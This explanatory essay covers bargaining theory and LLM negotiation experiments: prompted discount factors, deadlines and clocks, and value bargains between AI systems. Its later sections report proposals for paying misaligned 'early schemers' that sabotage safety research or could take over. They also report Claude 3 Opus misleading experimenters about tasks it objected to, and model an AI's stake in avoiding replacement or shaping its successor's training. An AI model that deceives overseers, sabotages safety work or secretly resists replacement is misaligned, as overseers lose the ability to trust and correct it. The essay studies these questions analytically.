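The results so far measure how agents respond to the discount factors in their instructions. A firm values a deal according to its own cost of delay, its economic patience, but it can give its agent any prompted patience. Liang and Xu tested which prompted patience benefits the firm most.

They fixed the other side's discount factor at 0.9 and set the agent's own to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then recalculated the agent's profits using the firm's economic patience, assuming first 0.9 per round and then 0.7. For each of the nine models, they identified the prompt with the highest average payoff. The table shows how many models did best with a prompt that understated, matched or overstated the firm's patience.

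| Economic patience | Role | Understating best | Matching best | Overstating best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 5 | 4 | Not tested |
| 0.9 | Seller | 0 | 9 | Not tested |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Liang and Xu advise sellers with an economic patience of 0.9 to match it in the prompt. But 0.9 was the highest value they tried, so the data don't show whether it worked best because it matched or because it was the highest. When economic patience was 0.7, every model except GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash (seven of the nine) still did best with a prompt of 0.9, which suggests that the higher value mattered more than matching.

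In Rubinstein's model, agents in both roles should claim the highest discount factor they can. If the other side believes the claim, the agent gets a larger share and the two still agree immediately, so exaggerating has no downside. With language models, a higher discount factor also made the talks longer.

For buyers, longer talks often cancelled the benefit of a higher patience number in the prompt. Buyers prompted with 0.7 got the same average share as those prompted with 0.9 but agreed 0.3 rounds sooner, so 0.7 is slightly better even for a firm whose economic patience is 0.9. Buyers prompted with 0.4 agreed another half round sooner but got 11 percentage points less of the surplus. Sellers' share fell further, from 49 percent at 0.9 to 29 percent at 0.4.

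The averages hide differences between models. When the penalty for delay was small, buyers using GPT-5.2 or any of the three Gemini models did best with 0.9. GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more per deal with 0.7 than with 0.9, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more, out of an average surplus of about $1,560.

Some of the recommendations probably reflect chance. Qwen3-Max buyers did best with 0.4 when delay reduced payoffs only slightly and with 0.9 when it reduced them a lot, the opposite of what one would expect. Each combination of model, demand, opener and prompt had only 15 negotiations, and outcomes varied widely.

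Chance also inflates the reported gains from choosing the prompt well. Liang and Xu took the best result from the three prompts in each combination and subtracted the result of the matching prompt, so the gain could never be negative. The average gain was 75 dollars for buyers and 18 for sellers with an economic patience of 0.9, or about 5 and 1 percent of the surplus. A firm that used these data to choose a prompt for new negotiations should expect a smaller gain. Statistical tests confirm that the prompted discount factor affects payoffs, but they don't show that the best value in the sample will remain the best.

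#### If both sides overstate their patience

Liang and Xu varied one side's prompt at a time and left open what happens when both firms choose their prompts strategically. In the theory, both firms should make their agents as patient as they can, and the split then no longer reflects the firms' real costs of delay.

Suppose the buyer's economic patience is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4. If both prompts state the true values and rounds are unlimited, the formula gives the buyer about 89 percent, averaged over who opens. If the seller's prompt also states 0.9, the buyer gets 50 percent. The impatient seller gains from the exaggeration, and the buyer can respond only by writing a still higher number in its own prompt.

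With language models, the exaggeration also wastes time. In the main block, the seller's change from 0.4 to 0.9 reduced the buyer's share from 71 to 52 percent and lengthened the talks from 2.82 to 3.39 rounds. If we discount the shares over the average number of rounds, the patient buyer loses almost a third of its payoff, while the impatient seller's payoff barely changes because the longer wait offsets its larger share.

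Liang and Xu's games without a discount factor come closest to the extreme case in which both prompts specify complete patience. The agents took 4.02 rounds in these games, compared with 3.39 when both prompts gave a discount factor of 0.9, and the average split was not significantly different. If each round of delay really reduced the deal's value to both firms by 30 percent, the extra time would destroy about a fifth of the remaining value, with no clear benefit to either side. Leaving the discount factor out of the prompt can therefore be expensive for a firm in a hurry.

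In every game with discount factors, both agents knew both discount factors, so the effect of a prompt could have come from the agent's own persistence, from concessions by an opponent that had read the number, or from both. Between two real firms, neither agent would normally see the other's instructions, and either could say "my discount factor is 0.9" even if it were false. In theory, a side gets a larger share when the other believes it is patient, so an unverified claim of patience should lose its value once every agent makes it. An agent could still make the claim believable by refusing offers and waiting, but its firm would then bear the real losses from the delay.

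## Checking whether language models act on a running clock

Liang and Xu's experiment measured delay in rounds, which an agent could count from the transcript. Much of the time pressure in real bargaining depends on minutes or days instead. For example, the buyer's authority may end at six o'clock, or the seller may pay rent by the hour. An agent can respond to this pressure only if it can tell how much time has passed.

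### Programs that read a clock

Older bargaining programs take the time from the computer they run on. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, describe a rule that turns the time directly into an offer. The agent starts at its best price and has to arrive at its limit by its deadline T. At time t, it has conceded this share of the distance:

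(t/T)^(1/β)

The designer chooses β. When half the time is gone, an agent with β = 0.2 has conceded 3 percent (0.5^5), one with β = 1 has conceded half, and one with β = 2 has conceded 71 percent (the square root of 0.5). Faratin and colleagues call agents with β below 1 "Boulware" agents, which hold out until late, and those with β above 1 "conceders".

If the bicycle buyer's agent starts at 200 dollars and can go up to 300, it offers 203 dollars halfway to its deadline with β = 0.2 and 271 with β = 2. If it uses 0.2 and the seller's agent comes down from 300 with β = 2 and the same deadline, their offers meet after 70 percent of the time, at about 216 dollars. Now suppose both use 0.2, but the buyer's deadline is in ten minutes and the seller's is in an hour. After ten minutes, the buyer's agent has reached 300 and the seller's agent has come down by about a cent. The side with the earlier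 deadline loses the whole surplus, as in the model in *Bargaining with Deadlines*.

This rule contains no discount factor and isn't an equilibrium strategy. Faratin and colleagues wrote it for agents that don't know each other's limits or methods, and they tested it by running different tactics against each other in simulated price negotiations. When deadlines were long, the most stubborn agents earned a lot when they made a deal, but they made significantly fewer deals, and agents that conceded at a steady rate did better on average. Faratin and colleagues had expected the most stubborn agents to earn the most.

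Real time became a standard part of such tests with the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest between bargaining programs. *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, an overview by the contest's organisers, Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), reports that in 2010 each agent had its own three minutes and had to keep track of both allowances. From 2011 onwards, the agents shared a single window of three minutes. An agent that can see the clock still can't predict how many rounds remain, because it can't predict how long its opponent will take to compute a counteroffer. The organisers wanted a deadline partly because an agent with unlimited time could learn its opponent's preferences by trying a huge number of proposals.

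A timed session also makes it hard to decide when to accept. An agent may miss a better offer by accepting early or lose the deal by waiting too long. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real time Automated Negotiation* compares the rules that programs in the competition used to decide when to accept. Waiting for a better offer until shortly before the deadline works only if the program knows the time.

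### What a language model can tell from text

A language model without a clock can judge elapsed time only from the text in front of it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes between the time a model spends writing and the time it spends waiting. If a model knew its own speed, it could in principle estimate its writing time from the amount of text it had produced. It can't estimate its waiting time this way, because a 20-word counteroffer looks the same whether the other side took a second or an hour to send it.

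Models are also bad at judging their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated how long a task would take them by a factor of four to seven. They predicted minutes, as if a person were doing the work, for tasks that took them seconds. Their estimates after the task could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

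One possible remedy is to give the model the elapsed time as a separate numerical input instead of as text in the prompt. *ChronoState* (2026) tries this for the narrower problem of deciding whether old information is still usable.

### A job negotiation against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether language models adapt to a deadline while they bargain. Two copies of a model, one acting as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate, negotiated seven issues in a job offer, including salary, starting date and vacation. Each agent had a private table of points. The tables left room for trades because the starting date was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager but only 1,200 to the candidate, and the values for vacation were reversed. Each side also had an outside option worth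 4,500 points.

Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The researchers deducted the time the model took to produce each message and the time a person would need to speak it at 150 words per minute. The prompts explained this, but neither agent had a clock. In the control condition, the agents learned the total limit once, at the start. In the other condition, they also saw the remaining time with every message they received. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit and condition.

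The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. Its agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4 percent) in the control condition and in 97 of 300 (32 percent) when they saw the remaining time. The deal rate rose from 11 to 56 percent with the longest time limit and from 0 to 8 percent with the shortest.

The offers hardly differed between the two conditions. In both, the final offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two agents together, more than twice the combined value of their outside options. But for an offer of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were about six times as high when the agents saw the remaining time.

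The model negotiated well when Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time. With limits of five to nine messages, 98 to 100 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the limit. Five messages were therefore enough, and the timed negotiations in the control condition averaged 6.7. Sehgal and colleagues don't treat the two settings as equivalent, because under a message limit the agents don't have to estimate time, and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one.

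The result also held without the speaking delay, although the limits had to be much shorter to put the agents under pressure. At 30 seconds, 1 percent of the control negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 84 percent when the agents saw the remaining time. At 15 seconds almost no pairs agreed in either condition, and from 120 seconds upwards all of them did. Seeing the time mattered most when the limit was long enough for a deal but left no time to spare.

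### Urgency, reminders and time tracking

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left, but it also reminds the agent of the deadline. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed phrase, "Deadline approaching--act with urgency", before every message an agent received. Agents reached even more deals with this phrase than with the countdown, although it didn't show how much time was left. Some of the countdown's effect may therefore come from making agents more willing to settle.

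Such a phrase is risky for a firm that wants a good price. It appears with the first reply, when nearly all the time remains, and may have the same effect as prompting the agent to be less patient. Both agents received it in this experiment, so neither had an advantage. If only one agent received it, that agent might concede more, as the agents with "busy" prompts did in Deng and colleagues' test.

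Describing time pressure once, in the opening prompt, can also have no effect. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house between 225,000 and 235,000 dollars. The seller had good alternatives and little time pressure in one scenario, and poor alternatives and a lot of time pressure in another. For three of the models, the median price was identical in both. The fourth, o4-mini, sold for 226,300 dollars from the strong position and 235,000 from the weak one, the opposite of the expected result. Because the researchers changed alternatives and time pressure together, the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

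In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran two more tests on three models. In one, every message repeated the total time limit but not the time remaining. In the other, they instructed the agents to work out the remaining time before each reply by counting all the words so far and dividing by 2.5 words per second. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own baselines because results for the same model changed between rounds of testing.

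| Model and addition | Control | With the addition | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reminder of the total limit | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reminder | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, reminder | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1, time tracking | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, time tracking | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, time tracking | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

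Reminders helped two of the models a little, so forgetting the deadline is at most a small part of the problem. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to track time had a large effect, and the model did better with its own estimates than with the countdown. The transcript therefore contained enough information for this model to adapt, but the model didn't use it until prompted.

The tracking method may suit some models better than others because it counts only spoken words. In the original control negotiations, GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents exchanged an average of 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech, against an average limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5-mini agents exchanged only 378 words, or about 150 seconds of speech. Most of their negotiations ran out of time, so much of the remaining time probably went into reasoning, which the method doesn't count. But this can't fully explain why tracking failed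 to help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, 95 to 98 percent of its control negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 21 to 60 percent of its negotiations with time tracking.

### Models that run out of turns

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models. The table shows the percentage of deals, averaged over the three time limits, and describes the control negotiations. A token is a word or part of a word, and reasoning tokens are the ones the model writes for itself before it replies.

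| Model | Deals, control | Deals, remaining time shown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
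| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |

Showing the remaining time helped in most cases, but only five of the ten differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some models had too few turns for the countdown to make much difference. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent so long on each reply that a negotiation contained only two or three messages. In the reply-time formula, a slow agent gets a smaller share of the deal, but in these negotiations both agents were slow and they usually reached no deal.

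Long messages had a similar effect. GPT-5.1 reasoned very little, but its average message would take 86 seconds to speak, so a 240-second limit left room for fewer than three. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that the Claude model's main problem was weak negotiation rather than poor time tracking. Its first offers support this, since they were worth only about 10,300 points to the two sides combined, half as much as the OpenAI models' first offers. But its long messages would have made a deal difficult anyway, and there were too few deals in either condition to separate these causes.

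A harder negotiation between a start-up and an animator had the same problem. At the three longest time limits, showing the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 0 to between 3 and 5 percent. This is the same direction as in the main experiment, but there were too few deals to establish that the effect is general.

The experiment also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better without a clock. People tend to settle shortly before a deadline, but they usually know when it is coming.

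The most important gap for bargaining theory is that both agents always had the same time limit and the same information. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often the agents agreed, not which side gained from knowing the time. A deal also kept its full value until the limit, so the experiment doesn't test patience. A test of bargaining power would have to show the countdown to only one agent, or deduct a different amount per minute from each agent's payoff, and then compare their shares.

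### Newer models with access to a clock

The models in the job negotiation date from 2025 and had no clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer models that could look up the time, though not in bargaining. The agents worked on 222 tasks, such as programming and answering difficult questions, and were told to keep working for a set period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent.

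These results show that a current model can follow a clock quite closely, but a bargaining deadline is stricter than this test. The test counts a run that lasts 63 minutes instead of 60 as on time, whereas an acceptance that arrives three minutes after a bargaining deadline is worthless. Even Astra was more than 5 percent late in 34 percent of its runs.

A clock also doesn't help an agent that doesn't check it. In one run with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable 5.1 thought for 10 minutes before it first checked the time, and it answered after 15 minutes. A counterparty with a one-minute deadline would have left before that first check.

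Without time cues, the newer models still judged elapsed time poorly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. When Sol had the full session record, which included timestamps, its estimates were typically off by 7 percent. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's by a factor of about 2.6. For Sol and Astra, most of this error came from short question-answering tasks, which are probably closer in length to a bargaining reply than the other tasks.

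The agents were also bad at predicting how long a task would take, and usually guessed too high. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual duration. If the same held for bargaining replies, an agent that needs 15 seconds to make a counteroffer might expect to need 45. With 40 seconds left, it would accept a poor offer because it believed it had no time to counter.

However, an agent without a clock may still learn its deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

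### What a wrong clock costs

A bargainer that follows the concession rule can lose a lot by misjudging the time. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent has ten minutes, uses β = 0.2, and estimates the elapsed time itself. If it thinks time passes twice as fast as it does, it offers the full 300 dollars after five minutes. If it thinks time passes half as fast, it is still offering 203 dollars when the ten minutes end, and it may lose the sale. With the same error and β = 2, it would be offering 271 dollars by then. An agent that isn't sure of the time therefore has a reason to concede earlier, even if its owner is in no hurry.

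An agent also needs a sense of time to benefit from its own patience. If a deal loses 10 percent of its value to the agent for each hour of delay after a refusal, the agent has to know how long the next offer will take before it can decide whether to refuse. An error that affects both sides' reply times equally cancels out of the reply-time formula. But if an agent is as fast and patient as its opponent and overestimates only its own reply time by a factor of five, it would expect 17 percent of the surplus instead of 50. It might then accept an offer it should have refused. A discount factor per round avoids this problem because the agent only has to count messages.

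Knowing the opponent's deadline is not much use without a clock either, because the agent can't tell when to make its last offer.

An agent that times its last offer perfectly still needs its opponent to treat that offer as the last. An opponent that overestimates the time left may refuse it and wait for a better one, and then both sides get nothing. The better-informed agent could announce how much time is left, but it would gain by claiming that time is nearly up even when it isn't, and an opponent without a clock can't check.

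## Applying the model when AI systems bargain over values

In a bargain over values, the two sides disagree about what makes an outcome good, whereas in the bicycle negotiation they disagreed only about the price. Suppose two AI systems jointly run a nature reserve. System A's main aim is to protect rare species, and system B's is to give visitors a place to enjoy. They have to agree on how to manage the reserve, and each gains to the extent that the agreement serves its aims.

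The alternating-offer model can describe such talks if we can put numbers on how much each side values every possible agreement, what each gets without one, and how much each loses by waiting. These numbers are harder to find than in a bicycle sale, where both sides can measure their gains in dollars. When they bargain over values, we don't know how 10 points on A's scale compare with 10 points on B's. The weighted Nash solution doesn't need that comparison. Changing the units of A's gains multiplies the product it maximizes by the same factor for every agreement, so the best agreement stays the same.

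### Who has proposed such bargains

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, aims to make it easier for two parties to negotiate shared control of one AI system. The parties might be two nations deploying a very powerful system or a couple buying a domestic robot. If they can't agree on how the system should settle conflicts between them, each may get its own. Between nations, that could lead to an arms race that leaves both less time for safety.

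Critch shows that a machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of two parties' utilities misses possible gains when the parties have different beliefs. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. An efficient machine therefore shifts weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Critch leaves the parties to bargain over the starting weights.

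In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the bargainers are moral theories. A person who is unsure which theory is right chooses as if the theories had negotiated and reached the weighted Nash solution, where each theory's exponent is the person's credence in it, meaning the probability they give to that theory. The published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), connects this to a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that moral theories could act like delegates to a parliament. The main rival method averages the theories' verdicts, weighted by credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one version of that method in the 2019 draft, but the published abstract leaves open which approach is better. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a related approach that gives each theory resources in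 proportion to credence.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that the people affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. In one formal version, that agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the same power. The imagined bargainers have perfect information and unlimited time, so none of them is in a hurry.

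Another recent proposal involves real offers to AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that has aims in conflict with its developer's but is too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's aims. In return, the AI might show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines whether states or individuals should agree on how to divide future resources before an intelligence explosion, a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress.

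| Proposal | Parties | What they divide | What happens without agreement | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Owners of a shared AI system | Priority in the system's decisions | Separate systems that may compete | Negotiation |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt | Moral theories | Influence on one person's choice | No fact of the matter, so the theorist must choose a baseline | Credence |
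| Levine and colleagues | People affected by a decision | The benefits of the decision or rule | A baseline without cooperation | Equal |
| Redwood Research | A developer and a misaligned AI | The gains from the AI's help | The AI is probably obsolete soon, and later AIs may take over | Not specified |
| Forethought | States in the main example | Future resources | A race that one side wins | Not specified, though the example uses an even split |

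None of these proposals bases a party's influence on its patience. But if the parties exchange offers and lose something by waiting, the model predicts that their discount rates will affect the result, whatever weights an outside observer would have chosen.

### Two issues that matter differently to each side

Suppose the reserve has a forest and a lake. Full control of the forest is worth 80 points to system A and 40 to system B. Full control of the lake is worth 20 to A and 60 to B. The systems can divide control of either in any proportion, and without an agreement both get nothing. (The figures for A and B here and below follow from the formulas and don't come from a paper.)

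If A runs the forest and B runs the lake, A gets 80 and B gets 60. A can get more only by taking part of the lake, where B loses three points for each point A gains, and B can get more only by taking part of the forest, where A loses two points for each point B gains. The agreement therefore stays the same unless one side has much more bargaining power than the other. The table uses the limit of very short rounds, in which an agent's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate.

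| A's discount rate relative to B's | A's weight | Forest and lake: A / B | One issue worth 100 to each: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.91 | 91 / 27 | 91 / 9 |
| One quarter | 0.80 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 80 / 60 | 50 / 50 |
| 1.5 times | 0.40 | 80 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 40 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 18 / 91 | 9 / 91 |

The deal is the same whenever A's weight is between 0.4 and 0.8. If the systems had only one issue to divide, A's share would double over that range. Outside the range, patience affects the deal again. For example, when A discounts ten times as fast as B, A's weight is 1/11, and it keeps less than a quarter of the forest and none of the lake.

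Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example for moral theories. One option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another has these values reversed, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. The Nash solution picks the compromise for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. A good compromise can therefore make the exact weights unimportant, which helps when nobody knows the systems' discount rates precisely.

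This works only if the systems negotiate both issues together. If A and B were equally patient and settled the forest and the lake in separate talks, each would get half of both, worth 50 points instead of 80 and 60. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this dependence on how decisions are grouped as a problem for the bargaining approach. In their example, a person must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. Of two equally credible moral theories, one gives much more weight to the first choice and the other to the second. If the person treats the choices separately, the approach recommends a coin toss for each. If the person treats them as a package, it recommends following each theory on the choice to which that theory gives more weight.

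The Nash solution also depends on the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement, a coin toss decides which system runs the whole reserve. Each system expects 50 points from the toss, so A would gain 30 from the 80–60 agreement and B only 10. With equal weights, the Nash solution moves to 75 for A and 62.5 for B, because B has less to lose if the talks fail.

Both systems therefore have a reason to misstate their fallbacks, as Critch points out, and they may misstate their aims too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents could negotiate by making commitments based on their values, which would show the other side what they want and which norms they will follow. But the paper leaves open how to detect an agent that only claims to be principled.

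An engineer who wanted a shared machine to carry out the agreement couldn't simply use the exponents as weights in a sum for the machine to maximise. With a weight of 1/11 for A, the machine would give B everything instead of carrying out the 18–91 deal. With a weight of 1/3 for A, it would value every division of the forest equally and need a further instruction to choose the 18–91 deal. Critch lists this difficulty among the problems to solve before such negotiations could work.

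### Control that lasts for years

Differences in patience can also create gains for both sides. Suppose A and B negotiate over control of a supply of computing time that starts once they agree and continues indefinitely. A's discount rate is 0.5 a year and B's is 0.05. If they divided a fixed sum, A would get 9 percent and B 91 percent. They could split every hour of computing time in the same proportions, but a different division can leave both better off.

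A cares mostly about the near future. The first 1.4 years account for half of the value A would get from permanent control, but only about 7 percent of the value B would get. The systems should therefore give A all the computing time first and then give all of it to B.

If the handover comes after T years, A gets 1 − e^(−0.5T) of its ideal and B gets e^(−0.05T) of its own. The exponents in the weighted Nash solution are 1/0.5 and 1/0.05. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising its logarithm:

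2 × ln(1 − e^(−0.5T)) − T

The maximum is where e^(−0.5T) equals one half, so T is about 1.4 years. A gets 50 percent of its ideal and B gets 93 percent. Compared with the proportional split, A gains 41 percentage points and B gains 2. With different discount rates, the more impatient system still gets half of its ideal, and only the length of its turn and the other system's payoff change.

Discounting also matters in the proposed deals with AI systems, because payment may come years later. Redwood Research expects the developer to keep most of the payment in escrow until people can judge whether the AI cooperated, and notes that this suits an AI without a high discount rate. A payment ten years from now is worth 61 percent of its amount to a system that discounts at 0.05 a year, but less than 1 percent to one that discounts at 0.5. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned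 AIs* distinguishes payments that an AI can use soon, which a short-sighted AI would tend to prefer, from payments that give it long-term influence, which an ambitious AI with long-term aims would prefer.

The handover has to be enforceable, though. After 1.4 years, A still discounts the future in the same way and would like to keep control. If A could stop the computing time and reopen the talks on the original terms, it would get another 1.4 years under the formula, and it could do this repeatedly. B would never get its turn, so it would have no reason to accept the plan. The proportional deal splits every hour 9–91, so B gets something from the start. That might make it the better choice if B doubts that A will hand over control.

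Deals between developers and AI systems have the same weakness, but there the AI is usually the one waiting. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are poorly placed to judge promises, since people control much of what AIs see. An AI that doubts it will be paid needs a larger offer to make up for the risk, which can use up the whole surplus. The *taxonomy* therefore favours short-term payments that the AI can verify and the developer can't take back.

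### When one side expects a successor

Suppose A and B both discount at 0.05 a year and bargain over a fixed sum. A's operator replaces A at an average rate of 2 a year, so A's expected service life is six months. A's successor takes over A's side of the talks but has different values, so an agreement reached after the replacement is worth nothing to A. B is not replaced and can carry on bargaining as before.

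The risk of replacement adds only to A's discount rate, which becomes 2.05, so A's share is 0.05/(2.05 + 0.05), or about 2 percent. A breakdown risk that both sides shared would make their bargaining weights more equal. If the successor shares A's values, A loses nothing by being replaced, and A's share is 50 percent.

The six-month service life is an assumption. The next table shows how A's share changes with the average service life and the chance that a successor shares A's values.

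| Average service life | Never shares A's values | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance | Always shares A's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 year | 5% | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 years | 8% | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 years | 17% | 25% | 42% | 50% |

A longer service life helps less than one might expect, because a rate of 0.05 a year is so low that even a small added risk outweighs it. With a service life of six months and a 90 percent chance of a like-minded successor, A gets only a third of what it would get if a like-minded successor were certain.

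Redwood Research doubts that a misaligned AI could count on a successor that shares its goals. If many different goals lead to good performance in training, two misaligned AIs are unlikely to end up with the same one. An AI that cares only about itself can't have a like-minded successor. Developers might also deliberately vary the training data between AIs so that different generations don't share goals. Redwood Research discusses this as a way to make misaligned AIs less likely to cooperate, but in the bargaining model it would also weaken each AI's position against the developer.

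A model in this position would gain a lot from making its successor share its values. It might try to influence the successor's training, but Redwood Research considers this a poor option in general. The model would have to work in secret and succeed where its developer had failed, and it might not know what it would want after more reflection.

How soon a replacement comes also depends on what counts as the bargainer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal would be with one chat instance or the underlying model, and whether one instance's agreement would bind the others. A single instance may last only minutes. If it cared only about what happened before it ended, its share would be practically zero. If all instances share the same aims, the relevant date is the model's retirement. If their aims change with the prompt, even the next instance might count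 as a successor with different values. The *taxonomy* argues that such inconsistency doesn't rule out simple deals, such as a payment for evidence that people can check at once.

The time between offers also has to be realistic. At a replacement rate of 2 a year, the operator has less than a one-in-a-million chance of replacing A during a ten-second delay. If the systems can't divide the sum into very small amounts, a risk this small doesn't determine the split, for the same reason as with ordinary interest. With a week between offers, the chance is almost 4 percent, and A has a real reason to settle. The example is therefore a better fit for talks in which people have to approve each proposal than for talks that finish within a minute.

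It also assumes that an agreement outlasts A. If the next model or the developer could cancel the deal, A would have little to gain even from a generous early offer. A foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes could help by holding the payment after A is retired.

### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have set different deadlines or discount rates for two AI systems with different values and measured which system's values prevailed. The closest negotiation experiment is in *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), where two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model discussed moral and practical dilemmas with opposing instructions. For example, one copy might be told to prioritize low cost and the other to prioritize quality.

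The copies had up to seven turns to reach a concrete agreement, as judged by another language model. The training reward was zero if they failed, and if they agreed, a language model scored their final answer for how well it served "collective agency", which the researchers define through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Training made the model better at resolving conflicts, and its answers were about as well aligned with collective agency as those of a model trained alone.

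Both copies had the same turn limit and were rewarded for their joint answer, not for advancing either side's aims. The experiment therefore shows that language models can learn to settle value conflicts under a turn limit, but not that unequal time pressure changes the settlement. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that when the copies had fewer turns, they failed to reach agreement substantially more often.

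Transformer describes an experiment that tested a deal with a real payment, though without alternating offers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, which sometimes misled experimenters about tasks it objected to, the chance to object openly. In some cases they also offered a donation to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But the money didn't change its behaviour any more than an offer to pass its objection on to Fish did. A bargaining model that counts the payment as Claude's whole gain would miss what mattered to it in this case.

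The forest and lake example would make a useful test because the theory predicts that differences in patience have no effect over a wide range and a large effect outside it. If A's discount rate rose from B's level to 1.5 times B's, the agreement should stay at 80 and 60. If it rose to ten times B's, A should get only about 18. In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, language models responded to large differences in patience much less than predicted, so A would probably lose less in the second case than the formula implies.

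### Should patience decide which values prevail?

Even if the prediction is correct, it's hard to see why a system's values should count for more because the system can wait. Suppose A wants to stop an ongoing harm and B wants to preserve a landscape for centuries. Each day of talks is a serious loss to A and almost no loss to B, so A gets less because its cause is urgent. If B didn't discount at all, it would get everything under the formula for a fixed sum, however weak the case for its values.

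Proposals that start from ethics avoid this result by setting their weights differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credence, which at least measures how likely a theory is to be right. Levine and colleagues find agreement attractive as a basis for AI alignment partly because a fair process prevents one party from imposing its views on the others. A deal that gives one side 91 percent because the other is about to be replaced seems to lack that protection, even if both sides accept it.

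One reply is that time preference is part of what a system values. If A cares little about what happens after next year, an agreement that gives B control of the distant future doesn't wrong A. Treating A as patient would replace its values with someone else's.

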